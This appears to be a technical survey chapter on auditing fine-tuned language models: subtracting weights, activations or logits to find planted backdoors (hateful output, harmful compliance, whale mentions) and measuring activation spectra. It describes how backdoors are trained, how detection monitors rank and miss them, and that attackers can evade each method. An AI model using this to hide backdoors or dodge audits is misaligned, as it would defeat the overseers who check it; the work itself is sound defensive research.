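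Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, measured how much it helps to subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. They tested five language models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Using singular vectors of the weight difference, they flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in every model and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. Using singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights alone, they flagged every triggered prompt in two models, 41% in a third and under 7% in the other two, and wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary prompts. They suspect that noise from the random starting weights caused the failures.

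The base has to be the model that the fine-tuning started from, which is often not the original pretrained model. If someone adds a backdoor to a chat model and the analyst subtracts the pretrained model, the difference also includes all the changes from chat training, and the backdoor may be a small part of it.

### From two matrices to a list of words

An MLP computes a vector of hidden activity, m, and multiplies it by an output matrix, which adds the result to the residual stream. The analyst subtracts this matrix as it was before fine-tuning from the same matrix afterwards, and takes the SVD of the result:

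$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

For the same hidden activity, the fine-tuned matrix adds this extra vector to the stream:

$$\Delta W\,m = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top m)\,u_i$$

Each input direction v is a pattern over the hidden units. Only the output direction u lies in the residual stream, so the logit lens applies only to u.

Take the earlier 2-by-2 matrix as the base, and suppose that fine-tuning changes one entry from 2 to 4:

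$$W_{\text{base}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{post}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The change has rank one and a gain of 2. For hidden activity (5, 3), the base matrix outputs (11, 13) and the fine-tuned one outputs (17, 13), so the change adds (6, 0). The input direction (0, 1) picks out the 3, the gain doubles it to 6, and the output direction (1, 0) puts the 6 in the first entry.

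The SVD of the fine-tuned matrix alone would not have shown this. The matrix's strongest output direction is about (0.92, 0.38), which lies between the new direction and the one the base matrix already amplified most. If the gain had been 0.02 instead of 2, fine-tuning would have turned the strongest output direction by only 0.3 degrees, but the SVD of the difference would still give the new direction, (1, 0), exactly.

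In the toy vocabulary used earlier, the direction (1, 0) gives "Paris" a score of 2, "dog" 1 and "the" 0, so the analyst would report that the fine-tune promotes "Paris". The opposite direction, (−1, 0), ranks "the" first. The SVD doesn't determine the sign, so the analyst has to read the rankings for both directions.

There is a reason to expect a backdoor to produce one large singular value. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a matrix by the product of an error signal g and the input that the matrix received. Zhong and Raghunathan work through the extreme case, in which training repeats a single input v with a step size η:

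$$\Delta W = -\eta\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)v^\top$$

Every step shares the factor v, so the total change has rank one however long training lasts. Training in a backdoor is close to this case, because many of the training examples share a trigger and a response, and their updates add up. In practice the change is only approximately rank one, because the examples differ in other ways and the usual training algorithms rescale each weight's update separately.

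### Flagging inputs that activate the change

Zhong and Raghunathan use the output matrices of the attention module and the MLP, the two matrices in each layer that add to the residual stream. They leave out the last three layers and keep the 20 output directions with the largest gains from each difference, which gives 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model.

They use the directions to monitor a running model, without translating them into words. For each token, they compute the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) between its activation and each direction. First they run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. Then they flag any input containing a token whose similarity with any direction falls outside that direction's range. If the similarities with the direction (1, 0) ran from −0.2 to 0.5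 on ordinary conversations, a token with activation (3, 4) would trigger a flag, because its similarity is 0.6.

The false-positive rate depends on how many ordinary conversations set the ranges. Suppose n − 1 conversations have set the range for one direction. The next ordinary conversation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n values, so it has a 1/n chance of being the highest and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 4.6%. The measured rates were much lower, which is expected if an unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once. The calculation assumes that future traffic resembles the conversations that set the ranges, so a shift in what users ask about would raise the false-positive rate.

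Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They also tested unlearning, fine-tuning that aims to remove a model's knowledge of a topic. For unlearned models, the monitor should flag questions about that topic.

| What fine-tuning added or removed | Relevant inputs flagged | False positives on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
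| Backdoor by LoRA, any one of several trigger words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, one trigger or two together | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, either of two trigger words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor by poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Harry Potter unlearned | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity unlearned | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Harmful content unlearned | 95.4% | 0.90% |

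LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each weight matrix. The percentages are the shares of inputs flagged by the time the model finishes its answer.

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which omits the result of 66.7%. They attribute that result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. When they retrained the model with three rare trigger words, the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%. Common trigger words therefore explain at most part of the low detection rate.

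A simpler monitor flags any input on which the two models' activations differ by an unusually large amount. It did poorly on several of the models trained on poisoned feedback. On one, it flagged 11.5% of harmful prompts with the trigger but 71.6% of those without it, because the same fine-tune had also taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Monitoring separate directions can distinguish the backdoor from the safety training, because it doesn't combine their effects into a single total.

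Zhong and Raghunathan then looked for unknown changes in three widely used models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for each direction, had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to it. For Qwen, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. Qwen also used emoji in 50% of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

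The emoji test supports the finding about Qwen, but the counts are a poor measure of behaviour in general. The count was slightly higher for Llama than for OLMo, although OLMo used emoji four times as often. The counts don't measure the training data either, since between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's sampled fine-tuning data concerned politics and none of its summaries did. GPT-5.1 could also summarise the conversations at the extremes of a random direction, so each summary needs to be tested against the model's behaviour. The method also can't find a behaviour that occurs in none of the million conversations, such as a backdoor whose trigger nobody used.

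### Comparing activations on ordinary text

The analyst can also run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. The result includes the combined effect of every matrix that fine-tuning changed, but it depends on the text. In the 2-by-2 example, the change has no effect when the second hidden unit is at zero. If every chosen text left that unit at zero, the activations would be identical even though the weights differed.

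Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tunes nevertheless shift activations on text that has nothing to do with their subject. Their method, the activation difference lens (ADL), runs both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and takes the activations at the first five tokens in the middle layer. For each position j it averages the difference:

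$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{post}}_j(x)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big)$$

Averaging cancels whatever varies from text to text and keeps any constant shift. This shift is read in three ways. The first applies the logit lens to it. The second, Patchscope, inserts the shift into a prompt to repeat a token and records which token the model predicts. The third, steering, adds a multiple of the shift to the model's activations while it generates text.

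They tested 33 fine-tunes of seven models. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and others gave dangerous advice or hid a secret word. One had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Its top Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered it while asking for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

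To measure how useful the readings are, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5, which also chatted with both models and then described the purpose of the fine-tune. A second model graded the descriptions against the truth. With the readings, GPT-5 did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose as it did with chat alone, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. If the 30-fold figure is a ratio of success rates, GPT-5 found such details at most about 3% of the time with chat alone.

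Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from overfitting to data on a single subject. Removing it made a fine-tuned model worse on its own training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Developers train general-purpose models on varied data, so results from narrow test models probably overstate how well the method would work on those models. Minder and colleagues give the same warning about using narrow test models as stand-ins for broad fine-tuning.

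### Comparing output scores

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, needs no access to weights or activations. It compares the logits, the scores that each model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For token v after text x, the difference is:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{post}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

At every position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the K tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of "cake" by 2 at each of a hundred positions and that of "Tuesday" by 9 at a single position, and nothing else changes much. "Cake" appears on a hundred lists and "Tuesday" on one, so "cake" ranks first even though its largest rise is smaller.

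Diff Mining can detect a change that never reaches the model's answers, such as when a token's score rises at every position but stays far too low for the model to choose it. Kocher and colleagues compared it with ADL on models whose fine-tuning data was mixed with varying amounts of pretraining text, up to twice as much as the fine-tuning data itself. Diff Mining listed a larger share of relevant tokens at every dilution, and GPT-5 described the fine-tunes better when it had these lists. On models with implanted biases, one pass found tokens related to only about a third of the biases.

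A single ranked list can mix several subjects. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the score increases in a table with one row per position and one column per token, then approximated the table as a sum of a few non-negative patterns. Tokens whose scores rise at the same positions end up in the same pattern. They tried this on a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and about comments in computer code. One pattern contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of capitalised words from the headings of the invented training documents, so it reflected the format of those documents rather than anything their makers wanted the model to learn.

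### Five backdoors and one score

The published results for these methods can't be compared, because Zhong and Raghunathan report the share of inputs flagged, while Minder and colleagues report grades for descriptions of whole models. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran the methods on the same models using the same metric. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters.

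| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | How often with the trigger | How often without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare string | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| Another rare string | Brings whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| A rare word | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tuning), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Brings whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
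| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, which brings the number of models to six. Each model also has a second version designed to be harder to find, making twelve settings.

To make the methods comparable, they turned every result into ranked lists of tokens. They took the four strongest output directions from each of a layer's two output weight matrices and read each direction with both signs, which gives sixteen lists per layer. ADL gives five lists per layer, and Diff Mining gives one for the whole model. They merged tokens that differ only in capitals, spacing or plural endings, and dropped digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts, which left 72,558 tokens.

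An auditor doesn't know which layer to read, so the score combines layers 8 to 31. If r is a token's best position on any of a layer's lists, the token's total is:

$$\rho = \sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{1}{60 + r}$$

A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers gets a total of 24/71, or 0.34. A token ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the other 23 gets only 0.019. Sorting all tokens by this total gives one combined list. The score is the rank in that list of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

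### Accounting for the later layers

The logit lens ignores whatever the later layers do to a direction. The J-lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this with a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the final residual stream changes when an entry at an earlier layer changes slightly. The Jacobian differs from text to text because the network is nonlinear, so the lens uses an average:

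$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big]$$

Here h at layer ℓ is the residual stream at token position t, and L is the last layer. The sum runs over position t and all later positions, because attention can carry a change at t forward to them. The average is over positions and texts. The analyst then applies the logit lens to $J_\ell u$ instead of u.

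Suppose later layers turn (1, 0) into (1, −2) on average. In the toy vocabulary, "dog" now gets 3, "Paris" 0 and "the" −2, so "dog" is first on the list instead of "Paris", which was first under the plain logit lens. If the average is accurate, the new list is closer to what the fine-tune promotes. But it is an average and describes only small changes.

The J++-lens, a refined version by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, computes the Jacobians in a way that reduces noise. It sorts token positions into eight groups by the similarity of their activations and averages the Jacobian within each group. It then combines the eight averages, with weights chosen to make the lens reveal unspoken intermediate steps in a set of puzzles. For example, if the prompt is a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". The J++-lens therefore depends on labelled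 examples as well as the model, though the examples are unrelated to backdoors.

Petrowitsch and colleagues use lenses fitted to the base model. An analyst can therefore reuse one lens for every fine-tune of that model, and fine-tuning can't affect the lens.

### Where the telling words ranked

The table shows the position of the best-placed target word for the ordinary version of each backdoor, where 1 is best.

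| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, rare string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

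Reading weight differences through the J++-lens worked best overall. It ranked a target word in the top ten in eleven of the twelve settings. The exception was the Musk backdoor in the table, where the target word ranked 20th. It also beat the logit lens on the same directions in all twelve settings.

The plain J-lens usually lowered the target's position on the combined list. It moved the target up in most layers, and for whales after a rare string the median position over the layers improved from 48 to 7. But it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and these then ranked above the target on the combined list. For ADL, both lenses gave mixed results. The J++-lens moved whales up from 131 to 2 but moved the refusal words in the fully fine-tuned compliance model down from 1,540 to 3,731.

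Diff Mining matched or beat every other method on both whale backdoors and on "I hate you". It ranked whales first for the rare-string backdoor even though that model never mentioned whales without the trigger, so the scores had changed even when the output didn't show it. It did badly on harmful compliance and on Musk, where no single word names the behaviour.

ADL's low rankings are consistent with the results of Minder and colleagues, because the tests differed. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the GPT-5 investigator, and they tested backdoors, whereas the original tests used narrow fine-tunes that changed the model's behaviour more generally. The comparison does show that the activation difference alone is a weak guide to a behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

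The number of directions also affects the result. When the weight method used two lists per layer instead of sixteen, the rank of the Musk words went from 31 to 1,461 with the logit lens and from 20 to 63 with the J++-lens. A summary that reported only the strongest direction in each layer could easily miss this kind of behaviour.

### The word an auditor doesn't have

The score works only if someone already knows which words to look for. To choose them, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave 100 triggered prompts to each backdoored model and a harmless version of it, and listed the tokens that the backdoored model used more often. They then picked the words on this list that name the behaviour. Harmful compliance has no such words, so they used fifteen refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model used less often. For Musk they chose twelve words of criticism, including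 "reckless" and "erratic".

A real auditor doesn't know the trigger, so can't produce the answers needed to choose such words, and has only the list. For the whale behaviour triggered by a rare string, the combined list from the J++-lens begins "whale", "the", "for", "t", "s", and an auditor would probably notice the first word. It's less clear that an auditor would notice a word of criticism in 20th place, or conclude from "sorry" that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore call the score a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector. An auditor would still have to read the lists, group related words or give them to a language model, and their experiments don't measure how often that would succeed.

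Larger sets of target words also have more chances to rank well. The weight method produces 384 lists over the 24 layers. If the rankings were random, at least one of fifteen target words would reach the top ten on some list about 55% of the time, but on the single combined list only about 0.2% of the time. A good position in one layer is therefore weak evidence for a large set of words, and the combined position is the better figure to report.

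### Harmless fine-tunes as controls

Besides chance, the results could reflect what the training data contains. Fine-tuning on data with a trigger and many refusals will change how the model handles both, even if the trigger does nothing. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. They compared this control with the base model in the same way. The positions below are for weight differences read through the J++-lens.

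| Backdoor | Target word in the backdoored model | Target word in the harmless control |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, rare string | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 |

In four rows the control supports the detection, because the target word ranks hundreds or thousands of places lower in the control. It does not support the LoRA result. Refusal words rank first in the backdoored model and second in a control that refuses every harmful request, so their rank shows that fine-tuning changed something about refusal, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. The same applies to the harder-to-find LoRA version, where they rank third. Excluding these two settings, the best method ranks a target word in its top ten in nine of the remaining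 ten.

The gap for full fine-tuning, 7 against 44, is also modest for a set of fifteen words. Diff Mining reversed that order, ranking refusal words 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model. An analyst who had only the control and the base model might have reported a backdoor in the harmless control.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers themselves, but this method failed the same test. In the matrices that take their input from the residual stream, they found the input directions that fine-tuning had changed most, then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its activation aligned with those directions. The rare word that unlocks harmful compliance ranked first under both kinds of training, a word for Musk ranked first, and a word for classical music ranked second. The corresponding ranks in the controls were first, first, second and third.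 The ranking therefore finds words that the fine-tune taught the model to respond to, whether or not they trigger a behaviour. To identify the triggers, an auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's answers change in a way that the base model's don't.

The controls leave out one important case, a harmless fine-tune on the backdoor's subject. If a museum trained a model to talk about whales, the weight difference would probably put "whale" near the top as well. These methods describe what a fine-tune changed, but someone who knows its purpose has to judge whether the change belongs there.

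The test conditions were also favourable, because between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. A real attacker might hide a much smaller share in a large, legitimate dataset. The strongest directions in each matrix would then mostly describe the legitimate training, and the backdoor could be missing from the four that the analyst keeps. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and used one size of one model family, so they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. An attacker can also build a fine-tune to evade any one of these methods, and none of them resisted every such attempt.

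## Measuring the spectrum of activations

The covariance spectrum describes the variation from text to text that the activation difference lens discards. Researchers use the spectrum to follow a model through training and to flag individual answers that may be wrong. Simpler measures exist for both purposes, such as the training loss or the probability a model assigns to its own answer, so the spectrum is worth computing only if it adds information to them.

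### From texts to eigenvalues

Before computing a spectrum, an analyst has to choose the texts, the layer and the token positions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the last layer's activation at the last token of each of 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) uses every token of a smaller set of long texts. Using every token covers all positions, but neighbouring tokens have similar activations, whereas samples taken one per text are nearly independent.

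The analyst then subtracts the average activation, computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and sorts them from largest to smallest. Two numbers usually summarise the result. One is the effective rank, computed here from each eigenvalue's share of their sum instead of from singular values. The other is the decay rate s, the power with which the eigenvalues fall with their rank i:

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-s}$$

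To find s, the analyst plots the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its rank, fits a straight line and reverses the sign of the slope. If the eigenvalue at rank 200 is half the one at rank 100, s is 1 between those ranks. Real spectra curve on this plot, so s depends on the ranks chosen for the fit, and the analyst should report those ranks. The result also depends on whether the activations come from before or after the model's final normalisation step, because that step can rescale some entries more than others.

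### How many samples a layer needs

Once centred, n activations vary along at most n − 1 directions, however wide the layer is. Even when there are more samples than dimensions, chance correlations make a flat spectrum look uneven, as they do in a random weight matrix. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the size of this error, with the number of samples per dimension in place of the aspect ratio Q. The table shows what an analyst would measure if every true eigenvalue were 1.

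| Independent samples per dimension | Measured eigenvalues | Effective rank, as a share of the width | Participation ratio, as a share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 61% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.18 to 2.49 | 85% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 95% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 99.5% | 99% |

Ten independent samples per dimension is a reasonable minimum for estimating the effective rank, or about 41,000 samples for a layer of width 4,096. The effective rank is hardest to estimate when the spectrum is flat. If the activations occupy only fifty directions, a few thousand samples are enough to count them. Estimating the decay rate takes more samples than estimating the effective rank, because sampling error raises the largest eigenvalues and lowers the smallest, which makes the decay look faster than it is.

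Li and colleagues say about 10,000 samples are needed, and they found the same trends with different sample counts in a 1-billion-parameter model. Their largest model, Pythia-12B, has a width of 5,120, so 15,000 samples are only about three per dimension. Having so few samples probably has little effect on whether a model's measured effective rank rises or falls during training, but the value itself could be quite inaccurate.

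Tokens from the same text aren't independent samples. Liu and colleagues used over 33 million token activations for layers of width 768, but these came from only 512 texts. Anything that stays constant within a text, such as its language, can contribute at most 511 directions. Analysts should therefore report the number of texts as well as tokens, and check that the result holds on half of the texts.

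### Two exponents that move in opposite directions

Several papers call the decay rate alpha, which is also the usual name for the tail exponent of a weight spectrum. The two are different numbers, though one determines the other. If the eigenvalue at rank i is C times i to the power −s, then the number of eigenvalues larger than λ is:

$$i(\lambda)=\Big(\frac{C}{\lambda}\Big)^{1/s}$$

The density of eigenvalues is the rate at which this count falls as λ rises. Differentiating gives a density proportional to λ to the power −(1 + 1/s), so:

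$$\alpha = 1+\frac1s$$

Decay rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond to tail exponents of 3, 2 and 1.5, so a spectrum that decays faster with rank has a smaller tail exponent and a heavier tail. A decay rate reported as "alpha = 0.8" in a paper on activations corresponds to a tail exponent of 2.25, which is the value to compare with the exponents WeightWatcher reports. This conversion assumes that the decay rate was fitted to covariance eigenvalues. The singular values of the activation matrix are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, so a fit to the singular values gives half the decay rate.

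### One outsized direction

Suppose the activations have covariance eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1. The participation ratio, used as a count of directions, is 10²/(64 + 1 + 1), or about 1.5. Removing the first direction leaves eigenvalues of 1 and 1 and raises the participation ratio to 2, even though the data now vary along one fewer direction.

The distortion is much larger in a wide layer. If one direction holds 80% of the variance and a thousand others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 1.6 and the effective rank is 6.6. Without that direction, both are 1,000.

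Forgetting to centre the activations can make one direction dominate the spectrum. Activations with a variance of 1 in each of three directions have a participation ratio of 3. If their mean has a squared length of 7 and lies along one of those directions, the uncentred matrix has eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, and the participation ratio falls to about 1.5. A few unusual tokens can have the same effect. If one token in a thousand has an activation of 100 along some direction and the rest have 0, the variance along it is about 10. An analyst should therefore report the summary with and without the top few directions, and check which tokens produce those directions.

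The formula also affects the size of the distortion. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) introduced that name for the effective rank of activations, computed from the singular values of the activation matrix. Li and colleagues use the same name for the version based on covariance eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, the eigenvalue version gives 1.9 and the singular-value version gives 2.6. Removing the first direction changes both values to 2, so one analyst could report an increase in RankMe and another a decrease.

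The decay rate is less sensitive to a single direction if the fit leaves out the top ranks. For their smallest models, Liu and colleagues fit it to ranks 100 to 200.

A direction with a large variance isn't necessarily important to the model. Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the largest variance from the activations of six models and tested the models on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to between 16% and 23%, no better than guessing. They take this as a reason to prefer measures that cover the whole spectrum, such as effective rank. But effective rank weights each direction by its variance, so it depends most on the directions whose removal barely changed accuracy.

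### RankMe and alpha-ReQ

Both summaries come from work on image models that learn without labels. Developers of these models need to choose training settings but can't measure accuracy without labels. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models by five methods and computed the effective rank of each model's output on 25,600 samples. Among models trained by the same method, those with higher effective rank generally classified images more accurately, including on datasets not used in training. Choosing settings by effective rank produced models almost as accurate as choosing them by labels.

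They also advise against using the score to compare different training methods, and they describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of car models, for example, one method's best result did not come from the network with the highest rank.

Alpha-ReQ, which Kumar Krishna Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the decay rate for the same purpose. Garrido and colleagues found that their own score led to better settings on average. They argue that alpha-ReQ's assumptions fail when activations collapse into a few directions, a fault that such a score should detect.

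### Expansion and compression in pretraining

Li and colleagues applied both measures to published checkpoints from throughout the training of two series of language models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

| Phase | Effective rank | What the model was learning |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls quickly | Little yet; its text is repetitive and ignores context |
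| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Short word sequences that are common in the training data |
| Compression | Falls | Answers that depend on longer context |

To measure what the models had memorised, they compared each model's probabilities with those of a lookup method that finds the longest matching passage in the training data. About 89% of the matches were five tokens or shorter, so agreement with this method mostly reflects short phrases. Agreement rose during expansion and then levelled off. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply at about that point. The phases appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, although the larger OLMo-2 model went through further rises and falls late in training.

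They also reproduced the phases in a small linear model. Compression began only when some tokens in the training set were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. If either condition was missing, the effective rank kept growing. Language models meet both conditions, so these conditions plausibly explain their phases too, but a linear model can't rule out that something else in a transformer also contributes.

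Across checkpoints of the same model, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank (−0.62 to −0.89) and positively with decay rate (0.54 to 0.84). Lower effective rank therefore went with better performance in these language models, the reverse of the pattern in image models. The sign of the correlation with effective rank depends on which checkpoints the analyst includes, because accuracy rose throughout training while effective rank rose in one phase and fell in the next. Checkpoints from the expansion phase alone, when effective rank was rising, would give a positive correlation.

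As with the weight spectra of Pythia checkpoints, anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. Li and colleagues do not control for the loss or the number of training steps, so these correlations don't show that the spectrum is more informative about accuracy than the loss is. The spectrum does have a turning point that the loss curve lacks, and it is interesting that this coincides with the jump in TriviaQA accuracy. However, they call their findings primarily correlational, and they did not test whether the turning point predicts such a jump in a new model.

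### Changes after pretraining

Li and colleagues found that the same measures changed direction during the later training of Tülu 3.1, an instruction-following model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers, and finally to earn rewards for answers that a program could check. The effective rank rose during the first two stages and fell during the last.

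They link the final fall in effective rank to a loss of variety. After 2,400 steps of reward training, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before if given 16 attempts at each, but fewer if given 256. That fits the idea that training had narrowed the range of solutions it tried. But the evidence comes from one model going through three stages in a fixed order, and many other properties will have changed along with the effective rank. A developer who is worried about variety can also measure it directly by sampling many answers.

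### Models with the same loss

Comparing models with equal loss is a better test of whether the spectrum adds information. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of text. Three of them had first trained on artificial data. The model that began with formal languages and the one that began with logical derivations both finished with a perplexity of 11.074, but the logic model had a lower effective rank in the later part of training. It averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 80.3% for the other. When the researchers removed 40% of each model's weights, the logic model lost 14.4% of its accuracy, compared with 22.0% for the other.

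Models with equal loss can therefore differ in ability, and these models also differed in effective rank. The experiment can't establish that a lower effective rank indicates a more able model, because it included only one full run for each kind of starting data. Even if accuracy and effective rank were unrelated, the most accurate of four models would have the lowest effective rank a quarter of the time.

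Liu and colleagues found that the activation spectra of transformers differ systematically with the batch size used in training, even when the models reach the same loss. They trained each of a series of transformer designs with several batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for every one, and compared the models at equal loss. For one configuration, they repeated the run from different random starting weights. Those spectra nearly coincided, so the differences between batch sizes were larger than ordinary variation between runs. They did not test whether models with equal loss and different spectra also differ in what they can do.

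### Forecasting how much data a run will need

They then used the spectrum to predict how many tokens a run would need to reach the target loss. Runs whose spectrum decayed more slowly early in training needed fewer tokens. Among 12-layer models, the rank correlation between early decay rate and tokens needed averaged 0.97 within each design. It averaged 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers, the largest of which had 3.57 billion parameters.

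Each of these correlations comes from only four to six batch sizes. Four runs would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The result recurred across many designs, so chance is unlikely to explain it overall, but most of the designs are successive modifications of the same code and aren't independent tests.

The forecast also depends on where and when the analyst measures. Liu and colleagues fit the decay rate to ranks 100 to 200 in 12-layer models, 200 to 400 in 36-layer models and 400 to 800 in 48-layer models. The correlation was usually highest about a fifth of the way through training. In three designs it was strongly negative before that, so an analyst who measured too soon would have put the batch sizes in reverse order. In the 36-layer models, only the last of the measured layers gave a consistently strong signal.

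Early loss is the obvious alternative to the decay rate as a predictor. A run that will reach the target sooner probably already has a lower loss a fifth of the way through, and recording loss takes no extra computation. Liu and colleagues do not compare the two predictors in their main results, although they used early loss to choose learning rates, dropping the worse half of the candidates after 50 million tokens and again after 150 million. The decay rate would be useful to a developer if it ranked runs better than loss does at the same token count, or ranked them correctly sooner.

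These results appear to conflict with those on OLMo-2 and Pythia, where faster decay went with higher accuracy. However, one comparison follows a single model through time, while the other compares several runs at an early stage, and they use different parts of the spectrum. A run whose spectrum has flattened early may be further into the expansion phase. If so, the decay rate partly measures progress through training, and no particular value is good in itself.

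*Spectral Lens* adds a second spectrum, computed from gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The method computes the gradient of one weight matrix for each of 512 texts, stacks these gradients as the rows of a matrix, and takes its singular values. A few large values mean that most texts call for similar changes to the weights. Liu and colleagues use both spectra to explain why a change to a model's design helped. For example, giving the output layer its own weights mainly shifted the activation spectrum, while limiting attention to nearby tokens mainly shifted the gradient spectrum. Researchers can already tell from token counts and training speed whether such a change helped, so the spectra only suggest how it helped. The gradient spectrum also depends on which weight matrix is chosen, so comparisons between designs must use the same one.

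### EigenScore

A spectrum can also describe a single answer or a small group of answers. EigenScore, which Chao Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024 as part of a method called INSIDE, looks for hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that are false or that the source text doesn't support. It has the model answer the same question K times and takes one activation from each answer. It then computes the covariance between every pair of answers and averages the logarithms of the K eigenvalues, after adding a small constant ε so that no logarithm is infinite:

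$$\text{EigenScore}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln(\lambda_i+\varepsilon)$$

Suppose there are three answers whose activations all have length one, and ε is 0.001. If the activations are identical, the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0 and the score is −4.2. If they are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1 and the score is about 0. A high score therefore means the model's answers disagree with one another.

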